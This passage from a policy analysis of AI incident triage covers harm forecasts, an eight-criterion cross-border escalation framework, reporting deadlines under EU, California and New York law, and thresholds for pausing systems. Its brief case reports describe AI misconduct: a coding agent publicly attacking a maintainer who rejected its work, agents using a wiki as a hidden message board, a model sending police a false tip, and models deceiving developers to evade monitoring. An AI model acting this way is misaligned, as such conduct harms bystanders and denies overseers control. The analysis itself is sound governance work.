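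The formula also assumes that B can keep finding new deployments. To reach 512,000 units, it would need 51,200 of them. Suppose that only 1,000 deployments contain the faulty component. Writing K for that maximum, the formula becomes:

Forecast harm = h × the smaller of K and N × 2^(t / T₂)

B's forecast drops to 10 × 1,000, or 10,000 units. A again has more total harm, at about 21,000.

### Total harm and avoidable harm

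With B capped at 1,000 deployments, a team that ranks by total forecast harm will handle A first. That would probably be a mistake. Suppose the team finds a switch that can stop either incident immediately, but not both:

| | Harm so far | Forecast at 48 hours | Avoided by stopping it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | About 21,000 | Under 1,000 |
| B (at most 1,000 deployments) | 2,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |

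About 95% of the harm forecast for A has already happened, and stopping the spread can't reverse it. Most of the harm forecast for B is still in the future. Avoidable harm is the part of an incident's total harm that a particular action can still prevent. The total, which measures how bad the incident will be, remains useful for other purposes, such as estimating how many victims will need help or deciding how much money to set aside for compensation.

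Avoidable harm depends on how soon the action takes effect. B reaches all 1,000 deployments after about 14 hours. A rollback that takes 12 hours would stop it at 800 deployments and avoid 2,000 units of harm, while one that takes 15 hours would avoid none. If the team can't stop B within about 14 hours, it may do more good by working on A, even though A grows slowly. The comparison should therefore use the delay the team can achieve rather than assume an immediate stop.

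A responder also needs to ask whether harm will continue in the deployments already affected, as well as how many new ones the incident will reach. A leaked customer list harms a deployment's customers mainly at the moment of the leak, but a faulty dosing tool can injure another patient every day. If each of A's deployments lost another 1,000 units every two days, stopping A now would avoid more than 20,000 units over the 48 hours. Even if B's harm recurred in the same way, stopping B would avoid at most 10,000, so A would come first.

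### Whether speed should trigger escalation by itself

Gomez and colleagues decided against making speed a separate criterion for international escalation. They placed "propagation velocity", one of their 27 candidate dimensions, within the criterion for cross-border spread because they judged that it affects urgency but is "not independently escalation-determining".

This position assumes that whether an incident needs international coordination is separate from how quickly it needs it, and that severity and cross-border spread are enough to decide the first question. Both assumptions are plausible in many cases. A chatbot that misspells a city's name doesn't need a response from several governments, even if the error doubles every hour, whereas a slow incident with mass casualties may well need one. The framework also has safeguards for incidents that have done little harm so far. Some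 events, such as the theft of a model's weights, trigger escalation before anyone confirms harm, and an incident with cross-border relevance but lower severity can trigger an alert, which leads to information sharing or technical support.

The opposing argument depends on three assumptions: growth will stay exponential until containment, containment takes hours or days to arrange, and earlier escalation makes it happen sooner. If all three are true, a severity threshold triggers the response too late, because the harm keeps multiplying after it reaches the threshold.

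The opposing case is right in a version of the example where one unit of harm is a loss of $1,000 and both incidents cross borders. A has caused losses of $20 million and B $2 million, so both are at level 3 on the MIT scale. Without a cap, B reaches level 4, at $100 million, after about 34 hours. If a 48-hour containment effort starts only then, the final loss is 50 times what it would have been if the effort had started immediately. An alert might help in the meantime, but only if it leads someone to begin containment.

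With the cap, B's losses stop at $10 million, which is half of A's present loss and still within level 3. Gomez and colleagues are right in this version, because a rule that escalated every incident with a doubling time under a day would involve several governments in a problem that ends by itself after 14 hours.

Both versions of incident B have a six-hour doubling time and a $2 million loss so far, so a score based on speed and current severity would rate them the same, even though they differ in how many more deployments the incident can reach. An authority could therefore apply its severity threshold to the total harm forecast by the time of containment, as well as to the harm so far. It would still decide whether to escalate based on severity, as Gomez and colleagues want, but could begin responding before losses reached level 4.

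Their argument for acting before harm supports part of this. They justify early action when the window for intervention is narrow, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the risk and its results. A short doubling time can narrow that window. However, their immediate triggers cover help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen weights and loss of developer control, so a faulty update such as B would not qualify. They also prefer criteria that assessors can apply with realistic information, which counts against forecasts because an outside authority may not be able to find out the cap.

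### Multiplying ratings and counting reach twice

Critics of risk scoring object to multiplying ratings that only rank things. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that tables that turn ratings of frequency and severity into priorities can perform worse than chance when the more frequent harms tend to be less severe. A queue of AI incidents can easily have that pattern, as A and B do.

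*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of the problem. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the second leak gets a higher severity rating and therefore a higher priority. Yet the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

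Data from the 2009 pandemic show the same distortion. Reed and colleagues rate people under 18 at 5 for transmissibility and 1 for severity, and those over 65 at 2 and 4. Multiplying the ratings, which Reed and colleagues don't do, would give 5 and 8, suggesting that the older group was in only slightly more danger. The underlying rates imply about 13 deaths per million in the younger group and 270 per million in the older group, about 20 times as many.

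One reply to Cox's concern is that rough ratings can still be useful. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who examined the concern using data on tainted blood transfusions, accept that a matrix can help people discuss risks and separate high ones from low ones. That may be enough for a first look, but not for ranking incidents that are close in risk. Curtis and Carey also warn that numerical ratings are only labels and unsuitable for arithmetic, although they note that some companies multiply them to get a preliminary ranking. A better reply is to multiply measured quantities. Harm per deployment, number of deployments and growth factor all have true zeros and equal steps, so their product is meaningful.

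Another objection is that a combined score can count reach twice. Gomez and colleagues do not score population size separately because they already consider it when rating severity. Adding reach to that rating would count the same victims again. In the example, A's total harm of 20,000 already includes its 20 deployments, and B's 2,000 includes its 200. Multiplying each total by the number of deployments again gives 400,000 for both, even though A's total harm is ten times B's.

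Double counting is harder to spot in a weighted sum. In PointGuard AI's index, a flaw in a widely used component could raise the ratings for propagation, supply chain and business impact together. A score that starts from the harm in one deployment avoids this, because it counts reach once, as the number of deployments, and speed only as the expected further growth in that number. If a team has only a severity rating that includes the number of victims, it can forecast that number and rate the incident again instead of adding points for speed.

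### False precision and early growth estimates

A score can look exact even when its inputs are guesses. PointGuard AI gives an example score of 7.4 out of 10, but it is hard to say what separates that from a 7.3. Curtis and Carey recommend five-point over ten-point scales partly because assessors waste time choosing between a 6 and a 7 when they can't defend the difference. Reed and colleagues deal with false precision by starting with two levels per dimension and adding more only when the data improve.

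In COSO's recent guidance, *From Guidance to Action*, Luttenton, Samp and Stone (2026) criticise "scoring theater" and apply a more practical test by asking whether a risk analysis improves a decision, speeds up the work or shows what will change when conditions change. By that test, a forecast with a wide range is good enough if every value in the range leads to the same choice. They also recommend agreeing in advance on signals that will lead to action.

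The doubling time widens that range more than any other input because it is in the exponent. If B's doubling time is four hours, its uncapped forecast is about 8.2 million units. If it is eight hours, the forecast is 128,000, so a twofold difference in doubling time changes the forecast harm by a factor of 64. The order of the two incidents is much less sensitive, because B stays ahead of A unless B's doubling time is longer than about 14 hours, more than twice the original estimate. A responder can therefore be confident that B comes first without knowing whether it will cause a hundred thousand units of harm or several million.

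Early data may be biased as well as imprecise. Reed and colleagues note that the first estimates of how easily a virus spreads tend to come from large outbreaks, which makes them too high. In the first weeks of the 2009 pandemic, the reported share of cases that died was 0.3%, about ten times the later estimate, because mild cases were less likely to be noticed. Early reports about an AI incident may similarly overrepresent the worst harm and the busiest deployments. These errors multiply in a forecast. If B really causes one unit per deployment instead of ten, and its doubling time is eight hours instead of six, its uncapped forecast falls from 512,000 to 12,800, which is below A's.

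Some evidence suggests that early estimates can be good enough. In *Early Characterization of the Severity and Transmissibility of Pandemic Influenza*, Riley, Ben-Nun and colleagues (2015) could estimate severity and transmissibility in a simulated pandemic well before the first affected population had passed its peak. But they had an established disease model and rapidly available clinical data. A team facing a new AI fault may have a few complaints and no model of how the fault spreads.

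The cap can make the growth estimate less important. If B can reach only 1,000 deployments, any doubling time shorter than about 20 hours gives the same forecast of 10,000 units at 48 hours. The doubling time still determines how soon B reaches the cap, and so how long a team has to act. But the team may learn more about the eventual harm from the supplier's customer list than from another six hours of counting cases.

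## Thresholds that trigger escalation or reporting

Scores rank incidents, while reporting laws determine whether a company must notify an authority, mostly by using thresholds. In a weighted score, low values in some categories can offset a high value in another, but under a pure threshold rule, meeting any one listed condition is enough. Suppose an AI system contributes to one death in one hospital and the fault isn't spreading. An index that includes reach and speed could rank this incident near the bottom, but the death alone makes it serious under the EU's AI Act.

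The same feature can leave a fast-spreading fault unreported. If a fault has reached 10,000 deployments and that number is doubling every day, the company still doesn't have to report it to anyone until it causes one of the listed harms.

### The laws and their deadlines

*AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) sets out the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", on which the Act's reporting duty depends. An incident or malfunction qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider of a high-risk system (a legal class that includes AI for screening job applicants) must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, and at most 15 days after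 it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if somebody has died, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach that harms people in several member states.

This duty has little practical effect yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the rules that define high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It does not postpone the reporting duty in Article 73, but that duty binds providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that identify those systems don't yet apply. Even after they do, the Act will generally cover a high-risk system put on the market before those dates only if its design changes significantly.

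Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the postponement does not affect the separate rules for general-purpose models. Providers of the models that pose "systemic risk" must already report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI and other developers have signed, sets deadlines for these reports. According to Hennis, the deadlines follow the same pattern of two to 15 days.

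In the United States, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act uses the same computing threshold and 24-hour rule but gives developers only 72 hours to report other safety incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time.

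DORA, the EU law for financial firms, sets numerical thresholds for reporting incidents. Gomez and colleagues list the main ones as more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in two or more member states, and costs of more than €100,000. The incident must also affect a critical service and, unless it involves a malicious intrusion, must usually cross two of these thresholds.

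| Rule | Applies | Time allowed | Does faster spread shorten it? | Do more deployments shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028 | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No | Only if they turn the case into a widespread infringement |
| EU Code of Practice | Now | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No | No |
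| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | No | No |
| DORA (not specific to AI) | Now | 4 hours after the firm classes the incident as major | No | No, but more clients can make it reportable |

Speed can still matter indirectly. A developer that sees a dangerous fault doubling every few hours has a better reason to call the danger imminent, which would trigger the 24-hour reporting deadline in California or New York. But neither state's law requires developers to measure how fast a fault spreads.

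Sources differ on how many other places have such laws. Mengesha and colleagues found no AI-specific reporting mandate outside the EU, California and New York as of May 2026, whereas *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also counts China and South Korea. They may partly be using different definitions, since the Chinese rule described in the latter paper requires companies to report "illegal content", which is not necessarily an incident.

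The American rules could also change. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, would originally have barred states from adding incident-reporting obligations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), one of the bill's sponsors published a summary on 19 November under which stricter state laws would remain in force, but the full text has not been published.

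### When the clock starts

Under all the AI laws above, the reporting deadline runs from when a company learns of an incident, not from when harm begins. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a case with a long gap between the two. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but nearly all of it came before Anthropic detected the tip, so a 15-day limit running from discovery would probably have made no difference.

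The reporting periods also start at different points. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. In the text published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours begin when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. The reasonable-belief test makes it harder for a company to delay reporting by putting off a formal decision, but it could cause disputes about whose belief counts. In the Hugging Face case, an OpenAI team saw some of the agents' activity weeks before the company's leaders understood it.

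When many deployments share a fault, it also matters who receives the report. Under the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the national authority. This order suits common-cause spread because the provider may be the only one that can see all the deployments. But each deployer has to report only if its own case is serious. Providers report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred, so one fault could produce ten reports in ten countries. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to combine them.

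### Eight criteria for escalating across borders

Gomez and colleagues designed their framework to decide whether an AI incident needs a response from more than one country. An assessor works through eight criteria in order and reaches one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination. "Alert" means other countries should receive information or offer technical support. "Discard" means the incident needs no international response, however serious it is domestically.

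1. **AI causation.** The assessor decides whether AI was a cause and how confident that judgement is. If AI played no causal part, the outcome is discard.
2. **Scope.** The assessor discards incidents in areas that existing laws exclude, such as military use. The framework adds no exclusions of its own.
3. **Immediate escalation.** Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, or loss of developer control leads straight to escalation.
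4. **Pattern.** If the incident shares a root cause with recent ones, the assessor rates the whole cluster, under the grouping rule described earlier.
5. **Harm.** The assessor identifies the category of harm (5a) and checks whether it has reached level 4 or 5 on the MIT scale (5b).
6. **Cross-border propagation.** The assessor judges whether containment requires several countries to work together. Speed belongs here, along with the route of spread, the number of countries affected and whether containment is feasible.
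7. **Irreversible cross-border harm.** The assessor checks in turn whether anyone can contain the incident, regain control, restore the technical systems and restore society to its earlier state.
8. **Near miss.** The assessor checks whether a narrowly averted incident exposed a weakness that other systems or countries share. If so, the outcome is an alert.

Only criterion 3 triggers escalation by itself. Otherwise, an incident generally needs both level 4 harm and cross-border propagation to escalate. If it spreads across borders without level 4 harm, it gets an alert. The role of criterion 7 is less clear. The paper's summary of the outcomes omits it, but the paper also cites irreversibility as one reason two of its test cases escalated.

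In the coffee-machine case, the bleach advice has made people ill but killed nobody, so physical harm is at level 2. The assessor would probably discard the case if all the shops are in one country, but might issue an alert if they are in several. The case would not be escalated until the harm reached level 4, whether the doubling time was six hours or six minutes.

Gomez and colleagues also considered detection latency, the delay before anyone notices an incident, but left it out because it describes the monitoring rather than the incident. That distinction is fair, but an assessor needs to know the delay to judge how far a fast-spreading incident may already have grown.

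### Triggers that need no confirmed harm

Criterion 3 draws on the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks that may cross borders. Gomez and colleagues describe these rules as requiring a country to always report smallpox, SARS or a new influenza virus that infects people, even if it has found only one case. They found similar unconditional triggers in nuclear safety and cybersecurity.

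The health rule works because an authority that knows the name of the disease already knows most of what it needs. Doctors understand how smallpox spreads and how often it kills, so waiting for a tenth case would add little information and could lead to many deaths. A laboratory can also confirm the diagnosis. A country must report an outbreak whether its cause is natural or deliberate.

Theft of a model's weights fits this pattern fairly well. It is a distinct event, the developer may be able to confirm it, and nobody can reliably recover a copied file. The developer probably won't see what the thieves do next, so a rule triggered only by an injury depends on somebody else tracing the injury to the theft. Loss of control fits less well, because no test distinguishes it from an ordinary malfunction as clearly as a laboratory test distinguishes smallpox from chickenpox.

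A faulty update is the least suitable event to use as a trigger on its own. Suppliers release updates constantly, and most of the faults in them are trivial, so knowing that an update is faulty is little help in judging how dangerous it is. A trigger for faulty updates would need some further fact, such as the kind of advice the model is getting wrong or the number of deployments due to receive the update.

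### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten AI incidents. They chose cases from the four high-risk areas in the EU's Code of Practice (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control) and added newer problems such as interactions between agents. In a walkthrough modelled on security teams' tabletop exercises, assessors asked whether the framework would have triggered escalation for each incident, at which criterion, and on what evidence at different times. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected or the data available from the developer, to see when the outcome would change.

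| Incident | What made it a useful test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored cyber-espionage with Claude Code | A distinct, severe event with a clear role for AI | Escalate |
| Grok deepfakes | Many small harms | Escalate |
| Exposed database at the agent platform Moltbook | A strong near miss | Alert |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | No clear start or end | Escalate |
| A coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer | Unknown operator and model | Alert |
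| Alleged ricin plot in India | AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| Israeli military targeting systems | A military exclusion | Discard |
| A school shooter's flagged chatbot conversations | AI as a missed warning, not a cause | Discard |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Several linked operations | Escalate |
| The Pravda network's seeding of AI training data | One source affecting many companies' models | Escalate |

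Five incidents were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. The framework worked best on the espionage campaign, which triggered immediate escalation. It also worked well on the Moltbook case, in which researchers got into the database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The realised harm was only level 2 or 3, but someone with worse intentions could have caused level 4 or 5 harm, and the near-miss criterion covered this possibility. The Pravda case is relevant to common-cause spread because an audit found that ten major chatbots, built by different companies, repeated the network's narratives 33% of the time.

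The framework worked poorly on the Grok and ChatGPT cases, whose harms were individually too small and didn't fit the severity scale, as an earlier section explains. The paper also presents two other outcomes with too much confidence.

Indian authorities disrupted the ricin plot before anyone was hurt, and nobody has confirmed that AI helped. Discarding the case is reasonable if AI played no part. But if a chatbot did help, this is the kind of case criterion 3 is meant to catch, and the causation test removed it before the assessor reached that criterion. An outcome such as "unresolved, check again in 48 hours" would suit such cases better than "discard".

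In the other case, a software maintainer rejected the coding agent's work, and the agent researched him and attacked him publicly. Gomez and colleagues list this case under loss of control, and loss of developer control is one of the immediate triggers, yet the result was only an alert. They may well be right, since a single agent's attack on one person hardly needs a diplomatic response, but another assessor could read the same wording and escalate the case.

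Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents can't represent every type of risk and that other assessors might judge them differently, and they recommend exercises with several independent groups. The test also has two gaps that matter for fast-spreading incidents. Nearly all the cases were already notable, so it gives no estimate of how many ordinary faults would set off false alarms. The published results also omit how long each outcome would have taken to reach, so they don't show whether the five escalations would have come in time to limit the spread.

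### Whether the laws wait too long

Gomez and colleagues' main criticism of current laws is that they mostly apply only once harm is confirmed. This is true of the AI Act, with the partial exception they mention for breaches of fundamental rights. Hennis gives the recent example of a swarm of OpenAI's agents that used a dormant German-language wiki as a message board in 2026. OpenAI later accepted that its disclosure practices needed to expand. In Hennis's reading, the episode led to none of the four outcomes in the Act, but no regulator has ruled on this.

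Their reading of SB 53 is broadly right but needs correcting in places. The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft | Death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk" that materialises | The risk must concern more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
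| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model's deception of its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but it must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it |

Under SB 53, weight theft is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to the definition that governs reporting (section 22757.11). Gomez and colleagues report that property damage is enough, but they cite section 1107, which belongs to the act's chapter on whistleblowers. If a developer loses control of its model, a single injury is enough to make the incident reportable. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion, which they present as SB 53's thresholds, apply only to catastrophic risk. They are right that deception is the only kind of incident that is reportable without harm.

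The 24-hour rule covers only a "critical safety incident" that poses an imminent danger, so an event must first qualify as one of the four kinds of incident. If thieves steal a model's weights and announce an attack for the next morning, the statute doesn't clearly require a report until somebody is hurt.

The definition of catastrophic risk has another limit that matters more for fast-spreading faults. It covers only three types of model behaviour: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised conduct that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, and escape from its developer's or user's control. If the coffee-machine chatbot ran on a frontier model and its bleach advice killed 60 people, SB 53 would apparently still not require a report, because bad advice is not one of the three types.

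Some of the pressure to widen SB 53 comes from industry. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that California will need to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

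The other criticism is that some legal terms are impossible to test. Gomez and colleagues argue that before a company can apply the AI Act's condition on fundamental rights, somebody must list all the relevant obligations, decide what counts as a breach of each, and translate that into signs a developer can see in its data. "Serious harm" to health has no measurable threshold either.

This objection is strongest in the first hours of an incident, when an on-call engineer has no time to interpret EU law. It is weaker against the law as a whole, because regulators and courts routinely define words such as "serious" more exactly over time. Numeric thresholds can also be hard to apply. A developer that sees only chat logs can't count the people in hospital, so it can't apply even a clear threshold such as "more than 50 people". A company can test a condition only if it has the data, and DORA's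 thresholds work partly because a bank knows how many clients it has.

### The case for high thresholds

A high threshold can greatly reduce false alarms because minor faults are much more common than dangerous ones. In a hypothetical year, developers might notice 10,000 minor events and ten dangerous ones, while a state office could properly investigate 100 reports.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
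|---|---|---|
| Dangerous events reported | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Minor events reported | 500 (5%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| Total reports | 510 | 16 |
| Dangerous events investigated | About 2, if the office picks reports at random | 6 |

The low threshold catches every dangerous event, but if the office can't tell which reports are the dangerous ones, it investigates fewer of those events than it would under a higher threshold. If it can sort the reports well, the low threshold is better, so a country with good triage can ask for more reports.

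High thresholds also give companies legal certainty. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Companies facing these fines can reasonably expect to know in advance what they must report. A vague rule will lead cautious companies to report everything while letting others justify reporting nothing.

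The third argument is cost. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the EU justified its postponement partly by citing a compliance burden "heavier than expected". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that differing state rules burden small businesses most. This concern applies less to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which cover only developers of the largest models.

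The work involved is also a poor reason to delay a first notice. SB 53 requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. An engineer could write such a notice in an hour, and the developer can amend it later. Investigating the cause takes far longer, so a law could keep a high threshold for investigations while requiring short notices much earlier.

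Wider reporting may also make companies less candid. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examined nine safety-critical industries and found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine hold back information. Aviation separates the two. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the voluntary reporting system and can promise anonymity. A similar division for AI would keep the legal duty to report severe incidents and add a protected channel for near misses. Voluntary US guidance issued in October 2026 has begun to set up such a channel.

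There is still no evidence on how SB 53's threshold works in practice. California's first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

### An incident that doubles every six hours

Take an invented incident that the laws do cover. A frontier model runs the heating in 100,000 large buildings through separate agents. Some agents start ignoring commands to turn the heat down, and others copy the trick from a shared store of tips. When the developer discovers that it has lost control, ten buildings are affected, one resident has heatstroke, and the number of buildings is doubling every six hours. If nobody contains the fault, it grows as follows before each deadline:

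| Time after discovery | Deadline that expires | Growth factor without a limit | Buildings affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | California and New York, imminent danger | 16 | 160 |
| 2 days | EU, critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | 256 | 2,560 |
| 72 hours | New York, other critical safety incidents | 4,096 | 40,960 |
| 10 days | EU, death | About 1 trillion | 100,000 |
| 15 days | California and EU, other reportable incidents | About 1 billion billion | 100,000 |

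The EU rows apply only if the system counts as high-risk and the EU rules are already in force. At this rate the fault reaches the last building after about 80 hours. The ten-day limit would expire almost a week later, and the 15-day limit more than 11 days later. Growth would slow as fewer unaffected agents remained, lowering the 72-hour figure to about 29,000, but every building would still be affected well before the tenth day.

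The legal deadlines are upper limits, and a responsible developer would report sooner. A report does not by itself contain the incident, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear what will happen after California receives one. The developer could switch the agents off without waiting for any authority. An early report helps most when the developer can't do that alone, or when building managers need a warning.

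Now suppose that nobody has been hurt when the developer discovers the fault, and that one affected building in 1,000 injures a resident. The first injury can be expected when the fault reaches about 1,000 buildings, some 40 hours later. Until then, the incident is not reportable in California unless the agents also deceive the developer in a way that meets the fourth condition. New York's definition also requires death or bodily injury for loss of control, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). If New York's 72-hour reporting period started at the first injury, it would end 112 hours after discovery, more than a day after the fault had reached every building. Gomez and colleagues' framework would escalate the case at ten buildings, because loss of developer control is an immediate trigger.

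A law could instead tie the deadline to speed, for example by requiring notice within two doubling times or 72 hours, whichever is shorter. The heating developer would then have 12 hours, and the fault would be in 40 buildings when the notice arrived. But early doubling times are uncertain, and a company facing a fine would have reason to choose the slowest plausible estimate. The number of deployments a fault could reach is easier to check, because the supplier usually has a list of them. A 24-hour deadline for reporting any dangerous fault that could reach more than, say, 10,000 deployments would cover the heating agents from the moment of discovery, even if nobody agreed on how fast the fault was spreading.

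## Deciding what to handle first

Long before most legal deadlines expire, a team has to decide whether to contain an unconfirmed incident and, if there are several incidents, which to work on first. It can prepare for both decisions with simple arithmetic from decision theory and scheduling, although these methods were not designed for AI.

### The first hours

Suppose the coffee-machine supplier has three complaints by noon. It knows which shops run the update and when the next batch goes out, but not whether the update caused the bleach advice, how many customers have followed the advice or how ill they are. Some of these questions can wait, because a rollback is a sensible first step whether ten customers are ill or fifty. Three other facts are more likely to change what the supplier does.

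| Question | Why the answer matters | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Is it still spreading? | If reach is doubling, later hours of delay cost far more than the first | The release schedule |
| Can the supplier stop it? | If not, staff may do more good by warning customers or working on something else | A trial rollback in one shop |
| Is the harm reversible? | A refund can wait until next week, but injured lungs may not recover | A call to the people who complained |

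An engineer can also test the suspected cause by asking the old and new versions the same cleaning question 200 times each. If the new version recommends bleach 12 times and the old one never does, the update very probably caused the problem. This takes minutes, and the supplier can cancel the next batch while the test runs.

### When to contain before confirmation

Let p be the probability that an incident is real, C the cost of containing it, and H the harm that containment would prevent. Containment costs C whether or not the incident is real. Doing nothing costs H if it is real and nothing if it isn't, which averages p × H. Containment is therefore the better choice if

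p > C / H

If a pause costs $50,000 and would prevent $2 million of harm, pausing is worthwhile when the chance that the report is real exceeds 50,000 / 2,000,000, or 2.5%. A responder who thinks a report is 90% likely to be a false alarm should still pause the system, because there is a 10% chance that the report is real.

The formula assumes that the pause works completely, that a needless pause costs as much as a justified one, and that the responder wants the best average result over many such decisions. H must include harm to everyone. A supplier that counted only the $100,000 it would have to refund, out of the $2 million, would set its threshold at 50% and leave the system running in many cases where its customers would be better off with a pause.

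At exactly 2.5%, 39 out of 40 pauses are needless. That is acceptable if each needless pause really costs $50,000, but the cost is higher if customers tire of interruptions and disable the safety monitor.

Switching off a useful system can also hurt people. Suppose a model that helps pharmacists spot dangerous drug combinations starts giving wrong answers about one drug. Pausing it costs the supplier $50,000 and causes another $350,000 of expected harm, because pharmacists miss other dangerous combinations without it. The threshold for pausing rises to $400,000 / $2,000,000, or 20%. If the pause would prevent only half of the $2 million in harm, because some hospitals run their own copies, the threshold rises to 40%.

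A narrower measure may be better. Suppose that blocking questions about the one drug costs $20,000 in total and prevents $1.6 million of harm. Blocking is then worthwhile if the incident is more than 1.25% likely to be real, and it is better than the full pause unless that probability exceeds 95%. However, the supplier can choose the narrow measure only if it knows that the fault is confined to one drug. Japan's AI safety institute warns in its incident response guidance that failing to grasp an AI incident's scope could lead to "excessive system-wide suspension".

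The probability is often the hardest number to estimate, and it depends heavily on how common real incidents are. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of unauthorised actions by agents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. At that rate, a flag is about 89% likely to be real. Lebanon24's Arabic news report *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* mentions a laboratory that disclosed six incidents in about 141,000 evaluations. At that rate, the same flag is only 0.4% likely to be real, well below the 2.5% threshold. The institute had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, and the laboratory may have missed cases, so neither rate applies directly to an ordinary product, and a team needs a rate from its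 own system.

The formula also compares a pause now with no pause at all, but a responder can usually wait for a test result and pause then. Let h be the harm that a real incident would do during the wait. Pausing now costs C. Waiting costs h + C if the incident is real and nothing if it isn't. Pausing now is therefore better if

p > C / (C + h)

Suppose a conclusive test takes six hours. If a real incident would do $200,000 of harm in that time, the threshold for pausing immediately is 50,000 / 250,000, or 20%. If it would do $950,000 of harm because it spreads faster, the threshold is 5%. Faster spread therefore justifies pausing on weaker evidence, even if the pause costs the same.

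One of OpenAI's products already acts on unconfirmed problems, one conversation at a time. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether an agent is following its user's instructions in consequential tasks, such as transferring sensitive data, and can stop the conversation if it finds a possible problem. OpenAI warns that the system can also flag legitimate activity. Stopping one conversation usually does little harm, so weak evidence can be enough to justify it, but the same evidence might not justify pausing every customer's agent.

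### Ranking incidents by the cost of delay

When several incidents need the same team, the order that minimises total harm depends on how long each takes to handle as well as how much harm it does. The scheduling rule is to divide each incident's harm per hour of delay by its handling time, and to start with the highest result. Harm can be measured in dollars, sick days or any other unit common to all the incidents.

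| Incident | Cost of delay per hour | Handling time | Cost divided by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing assistant overcharges customers | 100 | 10 hours | 10 |
| Booking agent cancels reservations | 60 | 2 hours | 30 |
| Translation tool garbles safety labels | 30 | Half an hour | 60 |

The rule puts the translation tool first, then the booking agent, then the billing assistant. The team finishes them after 0.5, 2.5 and 12.5 hours, so the total cost is 30 × 0.5 + 60 × 2.5 + 100 × 12.5, or 1,415. If the team starts with the costliest incident and works down, it finishes them after 10, 12 and 12.5 hours, and the total is 100 × 10 + 60 × 12 + 30 × 12.5, or 2,095, nearly 50% more.

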